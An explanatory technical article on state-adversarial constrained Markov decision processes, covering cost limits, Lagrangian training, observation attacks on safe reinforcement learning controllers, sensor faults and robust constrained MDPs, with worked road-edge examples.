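# State-adversarial constrained Markov decision processes: observation attacks and changed dynamics in safe reinforcement learning

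## Constrained Markov decision processes and the cost limit

A state-adversarial constrained Markov decision process (SA-CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must maximise a reward and keep a separate measure of harm, the cost, under a limit while an adversary falsifies its observations. The model belongs to safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward within such a limit. The adversary changes the observations by a small amount but does not change the physical world.

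Small changes to an agent's observations can push its cost far over the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained a simulated car to run fast between two boundaries, with a cost for crossing a boundary or breaking a speed limit. With true readings, the car's average cost was 0.16 per episode, against a limit of 5. When an attacker could shift each number in the car's observation by up to 0.05, the cost rose to 184 in an episode of 200 steps. The reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only task performance would have seen an improvement. That attacker could compute with the car's own policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks on robot controllers that don't require such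 access, only recordings of the controller behaving safely and practice in a matching environment.

### The decision process and its limit

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts in steps. At step t the world is in state s_t, the agent takes action a_t, and the world moves to a new state s' with transition probability p(s'|s_t,a_t). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in state s. The agent also receives a reward r_t at each step.

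A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

V_r(π) = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …]

The expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the transitions. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 10.

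A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, a cost c_t between 0 and some largest one-step cost C_m. The cost value V_c(π) is the expected discounted total of the costs, with the same formula and the same γ. The designer then picks a cost limit κ, and the problem becomes:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

Eitan Altman's work from the late 1990s is the usual reference for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). Many CMDPs have several costs, each with its own limit, but one cost is enough to show how a limit works.

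### The road-edge example

For example, a vehicle on a road can be in one of three states: F (far from the edge), N (near it) or D (over it). It starts in F, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | forward | 1 | 0 | N |
| F | back | 0 | 0 | F |
| N | forward | 1 | 1 | D |
| N | back | 0 | 0 | F |
| D | forward | 1 | 0 | N |
| D | back | 0 | 0 | F |

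A cautious policy goes back in N and forward everywhere else. Its rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so V_r = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.263. It never enters D, so V_c = 0. A policy that always goes forward earns 1 at every step, so V_r = 10. It enters D on its second step and every second step after that, which gives V_c = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.737.

With κ = 1, always going forward violates the cost limit, though its expected reward is nearly twice that of the cautious policy. Liu and colleagues call a policy that violates the limit but has a higher reward "tempting". The cautious policy satisfies the limit with an expected cost of zero. The vehicle can get a higher expected reward than the cautious policy, while still satisfying the limit, by choosing randomly between the two policies once, before the run starts. With probability 0.211 it goes forward for the entire run, and otherwise it is cautious throughout.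 The expected cost is 0.211 × 4.737 = 1, exactly the limit, and the expected reward is 6.263.

Liu and colleagues use the same construction to prove a general result. If some policy that breaks the limit has a higher expected reward than the optimal policy, and the agent may mix whole runs in this way, then the optimal policy's expected cost is exactly κ. If it were lower, the agent could mix in a few runs of the policy that breaks the limit and increase its expected reward while staying within κ. The random choice does not always have to be made once for the whole run. In the road example, a vehicle that chooses at random on each visit to N, going forward with probability 0.211, has the same average reward and cost.

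### Penalties and multipliers

A constrained Markov decision process keeps cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward and running ordinary reinforcement learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons against the penalty approach in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Designers cannot work out the right penalty for a desired level of safety before running the algorithm. A fixed penalty also does not account for a requirement to stay safe during training, even if it eventually yields a safe policy.

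The road example illustrates the first reason. Suppose each entry into D carries a penalty w. In N, going forward earns 1 − w and going back earns 0. What follows is worth the same either way, because the vehicle can step back to N from both D and F and earn a reward for doing so. For any w below 1, the best policy is always to go forward, with cost 4.737. For any w above 1, it is the cautious policy, with cost 0. At w = 1, the two actions are equally good. No penalty therefore singles out an expected cost of 1, but a designer who wants that cost can specify it directly by setting κ = 1.

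Liu and colleagues add that separate signals let engineers monitor safety and task performance separately and reuse one cost function under different limits. A standing objection is that this only moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. Ray and colleagues accept that errors in the cost function could produce unsafe agents, but answer that people can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a cost for striking a human would carry over from job to job, unlike a reward for assembling a particular part.

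The most common way to enforce the limit does use a penalty, but one that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. It forms the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ·(V_c(π) − κ)

and looks for the λ ≥ 0 that minimises the largest value any policy can give L. The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. With λ held still, the problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) sets out, so any standard algorithm can improve the policy. Then the price moves:

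λ ← max(0, λ + η·(V_c(π) − κ))

where η is a step size. If the policy costs more than κ, the price rises and the next policy has more reason to avoid cost. If it costs less, the price falls.

In principle, the Lagrangian problem has the same best value as the original one when at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). This is called strong duality. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) explains it geometrically. Each policy spends some discounted share of its time on each state-action pair, and both V_r and V_c are weighted sums of those shares. The set of shares that policies can attain is convex, so any weighted average of two attainable sets of shares is also attainable.

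In the road example, the right multiplier is λ = 1. Both actions in N are then equally good, and the largest attainable value of V_r − V_c is 5.263, so L is at most 5.263 + 1 = 6.263. Any policy that respects the limit has V_r no larger than L, and therefore at most 6.263. The coin-tossing vehicle attains this value, so it is optimal.

The same example shows a practical problem. At λ = 0.99 the best response is always forward, at a cost of 4.737, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, the best response is the cautious policy, the cost drops to 0 and λ falls again. The policy keeps switching and never settles at a cost of 1, although an average over the iterations can approach it. Neural-network policies change less abruptly, but *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that they also oscillate and overshoot, which makes agents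 break the limit during training. The usual update reacts to the sum of past violations. The paper adds a term for the present violation and another for its trend, as in a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Liu and colleagues trained their car with this version, on top of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-learning algorithm.

Ray and colleagues compared PPO with a Lagrangian version of it on 18 simulated robot environments. On a normalised average, the Lagrangian version cut the excess over the limit to 2.6% of plain PPO's, but kept only 24% of its reward. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) show that training can still end well above the limit on individual tasks. With a limit of 10, on a task where a point robot drives to a series of goals, the ordinary update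 ended at an average cost of 9.06 and the PID update, with its derivative term switched off, at 27.47. On a circle-running task with a limit of 25, the two ended at 19.94 and 23.37. Neither update was better throughout, and the ranking changed with the limit even within a single task.

The κ in the settings file is therefore a poor guide to a trained policy's cost, so the natural baseline for an attack experiment is the cost measured without an attack. Liu and colleagues' car had a cost of 0.16 under a limit of 5, even though the optimal policy's cost should equal the limit.

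### What the limit averages over

The constraint V_c(π) ≤ κ limits only the average cost over runs. Of every hundred runs of the coin-tossing vehicle, about 79 have zero cost and 21 have a cost of 4.737, more than four times the limit of 1. Liu and colleagues likewise note that a single trajectory of the optimal policy in their result need not satisfy the constraint. The version that tosses a coin at every visit to N has the same expected cost, but few of its runs come near either extreme. The CMDP treats the two vehicles as equally safe.

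If single bad runs matter, a designer can use a different constraint. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints, which cap the probability that a run's total cost passes some threshold, and constraints on conditional value at risk, which is the expected cost over the worst runs, up to a chosen fraction of all runs. The coin-tossing vehicle's average cost over the worst tenth of runs is 4.737, so it would violate a limit of 1 on that average. Most work on observation attacks still constrains the expected cost over all runs.

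Guarantees about learning use a different average, taken over training episodes. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes a soft count of violations, in which episodes below the cost limit can offset those above it, from a hard count, which adds up only the amounts over the limit. Its guarantees bound these totals, so an individual training episode may still be unsafe.

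The theory averages the discounted cost over an endless run, while experiments usually report the average episode cost, a plain sum over a run of fixed length. Ray and colleagues also write their evaluation problem with this sum, without the discount factor γ. The 0.16 and the 184 for the simulated car are episode costs too, although Liu and colleagues state their theorems for discounted values and train with γ = 0.995.

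Discounted and undiscounted costs can differ substantially. One unit of cost at each of 200 steps gives an episode cost of 200 and, at γ = 0.995, a discounted cost of about 127. The difference also depends on when the costs occur. If a vehicle incurs no cost for 187 steps and one unit in each of the last 13, its episode cost is 13 and its discounted cost is about 4.9, so it meets a discounted limit of 5 but exceeds an undiscounted one. A limit of 5 on V_c is therefore a different constraint from a limit of 5 on the measured episode cost, even when papers call both quantities "the cost". Some algorithms deliberately mix the two. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) adjusts λ using the real undiscounted cost of each training episode, because the learned cost estimate was biased enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies.

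Finally, a cost limit can be too loose to have any effect. No step costs more than C_m, so no policy can have a discounted cost above C_m/(1−γ). Once κ reaches that value, every policy is allowed and the CMDP reduces to an ordinary MDP. Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that this happens whenever κ exceeds the largest one-step cost, but this is a mistake because costs add up over a run. In the road example, the largest one-step cost is 1, yet a limit of 2 still rules out the policy of always going forward, which has a discounted cost of 4.737.

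The correct general upper bound for the road is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but the limit κ stops affecting the best attainable reward at 4.737, because the vehicle can enter D at most every second step and so no policy has a higher cost. The best attainable reward is 5.263 + κ below that threshold and stays at 10 above it.

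## How an observation attack enters the control loop

In a CMDP, the policy acts on the true state. An SA-CMDP adds to the CMDP a perturbation set B(s) of false observations that an adversary may show the policy in each state s. At each step, the adversary ν picks an observation from B(s), and the policy acts on it.

B(s) is usually a ball of radius ε around s, which includes s itself, so the adversary may also leave the observation unchanged. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) follows most related work in using the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every number in the observation move by up to ε. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) also considers the ℓ2 norm, which limits the straight-line distance instead. Both papers let the adversary use the full ε at every step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*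 (2026) sets one budget for the entire run. Under the ℓ2 norm, an adversary that spread a total budget of ε evenly over 200 steps could shift each observation by only about 7% of ε, so the same ε allows a much weaker attack.

### One time step under attack

Suppose the true state at time t is s_t. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The adversary replaces s_t with a false observation ν(s_t) from B(s_t).
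2. The policy receives ν(s_t) and draws an action a_t from π(·|ν(s_t)).
3. The environment carries out a_t in the true state and draws s_{t+1} from p(·|s_t,a_t).
4. The true transition determines the reward r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) and the cost c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).

The next step starts from s_{t+1}, where the adversary chooses again. For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the expected discounted cost from state s satisfies

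V_c^{π∘ν}(s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · [c(s,a,s') + γ·V_c^{π∘ν}(s')]

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove the equation for reward in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their proof merges π and ν into a single policy and then applies the standard result for Markov decision processes, so it also works for cost.

The adversary appears directly only in the action probabilities π(a|ν(s)), not in p, r or c. It also affects the value at s', because it will choose the observation there too. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, separates such changes in perception from changes in the dynamics, where the same action leads to a different next state. An observation attack can still change the total reward and cost a great deal, because the agent takes different actions.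 *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the returned rewards among the things an attack leaves unaffected, in the sense that the attacker doesn't tamper with the reward signal.

The attacked policy π∘ν is therefore an ordinary policy on the true states, as *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also points out. This means no observation attack can produce a higher expected cost than the most costly policy under the nominal dynamics. On the road from the previous section, that maximum is 4.737 for a vehicle starting in F.

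The attacker can also trigger only actions that the policy would take somewhere in B(s). For a deterministic policy, *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) writes these actions as the set of all π(s̃) with s̃ within the radius around s. If the policy takes the same action throughout B(s), false readings at s have no effect.

An engineer applying the model must decide where the policy ends and the environment begins. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the attacked controller includes everything that processes the action before execution, such as a filter that limits speed near a boundary. The choice matters when several components read the same sensor. If a stabiliser reads the tampered signal, but the engineer has modelled the stabiliser as part of the vehicle's dynamics, the same command moves the vehicle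 differently. The attack has then changed the transition function p, so the SA-CMDP no longer describes the attack.

### The value under attack and the value of the false state

An agent that receives ν(s) chooses an action suited to ν(s), but the action takes effect in s, and the next state follows from s. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating V_c^π(ν(s)), the expected cost of being in ν(s), as the cost the agent should expect to incur.

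The road example shows how much the numbers can differ. Suppose the adversary can only confuse neighbouring states, so B(F) = {F, N}, B(N) = {F, N, D} and B(D) = {N, D}. The vehicle follows the cautious policy, which goes back in N and forward elsewhere. The adversary shows F whenever the vehicle is in N and otherwise shows the true state.

| Expected discounted cost, with γ = 0.9 | Value |
|---|---|
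| Start in N, no attack: V_c^π(N) | 0 |
| Start in the false state, no attack: V_c^π(F) | 0 |
| Start in N, one false reading, then no attack | 1 |
| Start in N, false reading at every visit to N | 5.263 |

A vehicle in F can go forward safely. A vehicle in N that reads F also goes forward, but it enters D and incurs a cost of 1. If the attack then stops, the cautious policy avoids further cost. If the attack continues, the vehicle enters D on every second step. Repeating this one false reading at N makes the cautious policy act like the tempting policy of always going forward, with the same expected cost of 4.737 and expected reward of 10 when starting from F.

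An attacker who plans with a model must also keep the perturbed and clean observations separate. In the demonstration-guided attack, the attacker feeds the perturbed observation to a stand-in for the robot's policy to get an action, then feeds that action and the clean observation to a learned dynamics model, which predicts what happens next. If the dynamics model received the perturbed observation instead, it would make its prediction from a state the robot is not in.

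### From the SA-MDP to the constrained version

Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) in 2020. It has states, actions, perturbation sets, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor, but no separate cost, and its adversary tries to lower the reward. Observation attacks are older than the SA-MDP. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) traces them to 2017 work by Huang and colleagues, who altered the screen images that game-playing agents received. Altering those pixels does not move any object in the simulator, and the SA-MDP formalizes this by letting the adversary change the agent's observations but not the underlying state.

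Liu and colleagues, including Huan Zhang, first author of the SA-MDP paper, extended the rule to CMDPs in a 2022 paper that appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. Because a CMDP separates cost from reward, each attacked policy has two values, V_r^{π∘ν} for reward and V_c^{π∘ν} for cost.

The constrained version has several names. "SA-CMDP" is the natural extension of Zhang and colleagues' term. Liu and colleagues write of an "observational" adversary and observational perturbations, though an earlier workshop abstract of their paper used "state adversarial attackers". Xu and colleagues write of perturbation attacks on state observations in constrained reinforcement learning, and the demonstration-guided work defines an ordinary CMDP and describes the attack separately. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* presents a "constrained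 observation-robust Markov decision process", with constraints on the policy. A search for "SA-CMDP" alone can therefore miss work on the same or nearly the same problem.

### What the model assumes

Without an attack, the policy in an SA-CMDP receives the complete state, but few real controllers do. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) distinguishes the true state, made up of meaningful variables, from an observation such as a camera image or a lidar point cloud, and lets the attacker perturb the observation. The radius ε then limits changes to pixels or measured distances. Even when ε is small, a neural network may make a large error in estimating the vehicle's position from the perturbed pixels.

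Zhang and colleagues' definition also requires each false observation to be a state, but a noisy image may not match any possible state. The notation in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* avoids this problem by using a separate set for false observations.

The adversary is stationary, Markovian and deterministic, meaning it applies one unchanging rule, uses only the current state, and always gives the same false observation for the same state. Zhang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the usual attacks compute a perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed parameters. Their analysis also holds for an adversary that randomises, so the restriction to deterministic rules is mild.

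Xu and colleagues object that real attacks can build up over time. In their version, the change from one perturbation to the next must stay under an allowance that grows by α times the size of the previous perturbation, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, an allowance of 0.01 and a previous perturbation of size 0.05, the next allowance is 0.02. Because the allowance depends on the previous perturbation, the attacker is not Markovian in the state alone.

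The objection is weaker than it first appears. If every perturbation must also stay within the original radius, linking the perturbations only reduces the attacker's options. Against a frozen policy without memory, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the false observations, so the best stationary rule does at least as well as any rule that uses history. A policy that keeps its cost under the limit against every stationary adversary therefore also does so against linked perturbations inside the same ball. Xu and colleagues themselves define the worst-case cost over a fixed ball. Linked attacks are still useful for testing a policy trained against only a few kinds of attack, and they go beyond the SA-CMDP if the growing allowance lets them leave the ball.

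The policy is frozen during the attack. If the agent kept learning from false observations, π would change from step to step and the equation above would no longer apply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, also distinguish their problem from attacks that falsify rewards or costs during training.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning* assumes it knows both the decision process and the agent's policy. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* assumes it knows nothing about the dynamics, and the demonstration-guided attack has no access to the policy. In all three, the attacker can read the current true state or the clean sensor signal. The SA-CMDP restricts only what the adversary may show the agent, so its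 worst case assumes unlimited knowledge. An attacker who can inject a signal but cannot read the sensor is weaker than this worst case.

### Chosen errors and random noise

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent also doesn't see the true state. The probability of each observation is fixed given the state and, sometimes, the last action. An agent that knows these probabilities can combine them with its past observations and actions to work out how likely each state is. Zhang and colleagues say that a POMDP's observation probabilities cannot capture the worst case in an SA-CMDP, because the worst adversary depends on the agent's policy and these probabilities do not.

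In the road example, suppose a noisy sensor reports F on a random 10% of visits to N and is otherwise correct. The cautious vehicle then enters D on a tenth of its visits to N, and its expected cost is 0.1 × 4.737 = 0.474, less than half the limit of 1. The sensor could err on about 21% of visits before the expected cost exceeded the limit. An adversary that can choose when to show the same false reading shows it on every visit, which raises the expected cost to 4.737 without making any single error larger.

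If ν is fixed and the agent may adapt, the agent faces a POMDP in which ν supplies the observations. Zhang and colleagues point out that such problems usually need history-dependent policies. In their grid-world example, an adversary that could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position repeatedly drove an otherwise optimal agent into traps. A POMDP solver then found a history-dependent policy that was robust to that adversary.

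Memory works even better on the road. The vehicle starts in F and going forward takes it to N, so it can alternate forward and back without using the sensor. It earns 5.263, the same as the cautious policy without an attack, at zero cost. This only works because every action on this road has only one possible result. If the wheels sometimes slipped, the vehicle could not track its position from its actions alone and would need its sensor again.

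In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute how far a POMDP's real observation probabilities may deviate from the assumed ones before a given policy's value drops below a threshold. Their motivating example is VIPER, a NASA rover designed for the Moon's polar regions, whose sensors may degrade or differ from what the designers assumed. The deviation may stay the same throughout the run, as with a miscalibrated camera, or vary with the history, which also covers an attacker who exploits the policy's memory. Their method takes polynomial time when the deviation can vary with the history but may take exponential time when it must stay the same, even though the history-dependent case allows a stronger opponent.

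Their measure also differs from an attack radius because it limits the change in the observation probabilities, whereas ε limits the distance between the true state and any single false observation. If a sensor rarely errs but then reports a position far from the truth, this can count as a small deviation under Kraske and colleagues' measure, even though the false reports lie outside every small ball in an SA-CMDP. A sensor that is slightly wrong at every step may count as a large deviation under their measure while its reports stay within a small ball.

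### Tampered sensors and faulty sensors

The SA-CMDP fits a malicious attack best when the attacker alters data between the sensor and the policy. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an attacker who adds imperceptible noise to a robot's camera image while the object in front of the robot stays where it was. It also mentions man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker intercepts and changes a data stream. A falsified position signal can fit equally well, because it can change a car's GPS reading without moving the car.

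How well the model fits depends on the size and reach of the attack. A spoofed position that is off by a metre may lie inside B(s), but one on another street probably does not. A spoofed signal may also reach every vehicle in the area. If other drivers or their software respond to it, the surrounding traffic behaves differently, which changes the transition probabilities the car faces.

A fault can also be modelled by ν, with no attacker involved. Liu and colleagues mention sensor noise and errors in the perception software that supplies the policy. A constant bias smaller than ε fits this model especially well because it is stationary, Markovian and deterministic. Suppose the road sensor reports the vehicle one state further from the edge than it is, so that it shows F in N, N in D, and F in F. The cautious vehicle goes forward from F and again from N, enters D, and then goes back to F because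 the sensor reports N. Its expected cost is 3.321, well over the limit of 1, and its expected reward rises from 5.263 to 7.011. With a bias towards the edge, the sensor reports N when the vehicle is in F, so the vehicle tries to go back and stays in F for ever, with zero reward and zero cost.

Accidental faults are seldom as harmful as the worst ν, because nothing steers them towards danger. A limit that holds in the worst case also covers them, provided they stay inside the radius ε. An offset that drifts by 0.001 per step stays within a radius of 0.05 for only 50 steps. Until then the worst case covers it, even though a growing offset is not a stationary rule. Ordinary sensor noise can also leave the radius if it follows a bell curve, which has no maximum. When its standard deviation is half of ε, about one reading in 22 falls outside the radius, and a run of 200 steps is almost certain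 to contain at least one such reading.

In *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, Yan and Sun (2024) study a hybrid car that must save fuel while keeping its battery charge in balance. They note that noise, or protocols that protect confidential data, can distort the charge reading. This fits the state-adversarial model, since a wrong reading does not itself change the battery's charge. If balance means ending with the same charge as at the start, and one sensor takes both readings, a constant bias cancels out but drift does not. Yan and Sun also count deviations from the expected speed as observational perturbations. These fit the model less clearly, because a car that actually drives faster than planned uses a different amount of energy, which is a physical change.

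The model fits worst when a reading is missing or late. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) adopts the SA-MDP for navigation with denied or faulty sensors, on the grounds that the adversary can be a static part of the environment. That is reasonable for a wrong reading, but a missing reading provides no observation until software fills the gap. If the software inserts a zero, the error is as large as the true value, which may be far more than ε. If it repeats the last valid reading, the observation depends on an earlier state, so an adversary that uses only the current state cannot reproduce it.

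A delay causes the same difficulty. At 20 metres per second, a position reading that arrives a tenth of a second late is off by 2 metres. Engineers can restore the Markov property by adding recent readings to the state. They can also cover the delay with a worst-case limit on the error, but its radius must be at least 2 metres, so a radius of 5 centimetres would be too small.

### A safety monitor on the same sensor

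The cost in an SA-CMDP, c(s,a,s'), depends on the true transition, and *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* argues that safety can only be defined on the true state. Researchers can read that state in a simulation, but a safety monitor on a deployed vehicle has to estimate the cost from sensors. If the monitor uses the tampered sensor, it computes c(ν(s),a,ν(s')) instead.

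In the biased road sensor example, the vehicle passes through F, N and D in turn, but the sensor reports F, F and N. The monitor never registers D and reports a cost of zero, while the true expected cost is 3.321. An algorithm that kept adjusting its Lagrange multiplier from this monitor would reduce the multiplier and so penalize cost less, because the vehicle appears to be well under the limit.

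A deliberate attacker that hides entries into D from the monitor causes less cost. The adversary that falsifies the observation only in N reaches a cost of 4.737, but it shows D truthfully, so the monitor would notice each entry. To hide D, the attacker has to show N there, which makes the cautious vehicle retreat to F and delays its next entry into D.

A monitor with a model of the dynamics could still detect the false readings. Going forward from F always leads to N, so the monitor would reject two readings of F with a forward action between them. This check becomes much harder when the vehicle's movements are uncertain and the errors are small. A separate sensor at the road edge would record the entries into D directly, provided the attacker could not attack it too.

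### A controller with memory

Many controllers combine the current reading with earlier ones. If m_t is the controller's memory, the loop becomes

m_{t+1} = g(m_t, ν(s_t)), with a_t drawn from π(·|m_{t+1})

where g is the rule for updating the memory. The environment still draws the next state from p(·|s_t,a_t). The action, however, now depends on every false reading that has left a trace in m, so the attacked policy is no longer a function of the current state. To compute its cost, one has to follow the physical state and the memory together. Kraske and colleagues do this for controllers with a finite number of memory settings, and they prove that the worst deviation need only depend on the current setting, with no need to consider the whole history.

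If a controller has memory, an error can remain after the attack ends. For example, if a position filter keeps 90% of its old estimate and adds 10% of the new reading, one reading that is wrong by 1 metre shifts the estimate by 10 centimetres, and about 3.5 centimetres of that error remain ten steps later. By contrast, if a policy reads the last four camera images, one false image stays among its inputs for only four steps.

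Errors can also accumulate. Suppose a controller estimates its position by adding up speed readings, ten per second, and an attacker raises each reading by 0.05 metres per second. After 200 steps the estimate is off by one metre. The error in the estimate keeps growing even though each reading stays within its radius, because ε limits only the error in a single input. A test that attacks one step at a time would miss this accumulated error.

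Memory can still make a controller safer, as it did for the vehicle that alternated its actions. Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 experiments on continuous control tasks that policies built on long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which keep an internal record of past inputs, could withstand attacks better than networks that used only the current observation.

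## Observation attacks and changed dynamics compared

A vehicle with accurate sensors may still behave differently from the simulator in which it learned. Ice can lengthen its braking distance, for example, or a worn motor may deliver less force. Robust reinforcement learning models such changes by varying the transition probabilities p(s'|s,a), whereas an SA-CMDP keeps them fixed. Both approaches require a cost limit to hold in the worst case, but false observations and model errors can make a vehicle do different things, and a policy that withstands one may fail against the other.

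### The robust constrained Markov decision process

A robust CMDP replaces the single transition function p with an uncertainty set U of transition functions, also called kernels. The policy must respect the cost limit under every kernel in U. Among the policies that do, the designer wants the one with the best worst-case reward:

maximise min_{p∈U} V_r(π,p) subject to max_{p∈U} V_c(π,p) ≤ κ

In *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020), Russel, Benosman and Van Baar proposed this model by adding a cost limit to the older robust Markov decision process, which has uncertain transitions. They wanted policies trained in simulation to stay safe in the real world. Wang and colleagues give the example of a drone that uses more energy in reality than in training, runs out of battery and crashes.

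The agent in a robust CMDP sees the true state. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with their own model, in which the adversary changes only the observation. They recommend robust MDPs for changes in physical parameters such as mass or length.

Suppose the road from the earlier sections is slippery, so that going back from any state fails with probability q and the vehicle slides into D instead of reaching F. The designer knows only that q lies between 0 and 0.2. Every step that ends in D has a cost of 1, including a slide that starts there. Assigning the cost to going forward in N instead would make no difference on a dry road, but on a slippery road it would leave slides without a cost.

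Without slides, the best policy for κ = 1 goes forward on 21.1% of visits to N and earns a reward of 6.263. If back slides 20% of the time, the same policy has an expected cost of 1.747, which exceeds the limit. The best policy for the robust problem goes forward on only 1.4% of visits to N. Its worst-case cost is exactly 1 and its reward is 5.329, so protecting against the slide reduces the reward by about 15%.

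### Uncertainty sets and rectangularity

An uncertainty set can come from data. For each state and action, Russel and colleagues take a nominal distribution p̄ over next states, estimated from recorded transitions, and admit every distribution p that satisfies

Σ_{s'} |p(s'|s,a) − p̄(s'|s,a)| ≤ ψ, with ψ = √((2/n)·ln(S·A·2^S/δ))

n is the number of recorded transitions from that state and action, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted probability that some true distribution lies outside its set. In the road example, S = 3 and A = 2, so with δ = 0.05 and 86 records for each state and action, ψ is about 0.4. Moving a probability of 0.2 from F to D changes the sum by 0.4, so with 86 records the set allows a slide probability of about 20%. The set also allows errors that the example leaves out, such as overshooting from F straight into D when going forward.

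Four times as many records would halve ψ. The attack radius ε in an SA-CMDP would not shrink, because it describes what an attacker or a faulty sensor can do, which does not depend on the amount of driving data.

Most algorithms assume that U is rectangular. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the next-state distribution for each state-action pair can vary independently of the others. In an s-rectangular set, this independence holds between states but not necessarily between actions in the same state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, relates both kinds to two-player games between the agent and nature. The (s,a)-rectangular model corresponds to a game with perfect information, in which nature can respond to the agent's action, and the s-rectangular model to one in which both players choose at the same time.

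A rectangular set can overstate the worst-case cost. Suppose the designer knows that ice covers only one of the three road states, but not which. A policy that always goes back then has a worst-case cost of 1.695, which occurs when the ice is in F. A rectangular set cannot limit the ice to one state, so it allows all three to be icy at once and gives a worst-case cost of 2.

In return, the worst case becomes much easier to compute. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that, if each (s,a) set is also compact and convex, every fixed stationary policy has a worst-case kernel that does not change over time. Without rectangularity, evaluating a policy's worst case is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently, as Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity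 Guarantees*.

### Why the Lagrangian method loses its guarantee

In an ordinary CMDP with a fixed multiplier λ, subtracting λc from the reward gives an ordinary MDP. This does not work in a robust CMDP, because the kernel worst for reward may differ from the kernel worst for cost. The reward value under one kernel minus λ times the cost value under another is not the value of any single MDP.

Russel and colleagues simplify the problem by using one kernel for both the reward and cost values, since a real agent follows only one trajectory. The designer chooses whether that kernel is the worst for reward or for cost. If it is the worst for reward, the cost is no longer evaluated in its own worst case during training. In their test, where the agent ordered stock to meet random demand, the robust policy with a constraint had a higher expected return than the robust policy without one. A constraint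 cannot improve the best attainable worst-case return, so the gain must come from imperfect training or from measuring something other than the worst case.

Wang and colleagues object that the worst kernel changes with the policy and that Russel and colleagues' gradient ignores this change. When the worst kernel is unique, this objection is too strong, because Danskin's theorem, a standard result on the gradient of a maximum, allows the change to be ignored. Using one kernel for two different worst cases is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues' method follows the gradients of both robust values. They prove that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement, and that the resulting policy meets its constraint under every kernel in U, but they do not prove that it is the best such policy.

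Their theory also barely covers safety during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method that also handles continuous states. Each iteration first searches near the current policy for one with a better worst-case reward, then projects the result back towards the constraint. The paper bounds both the change in worst-case reward and the constraint violation at every iteration.

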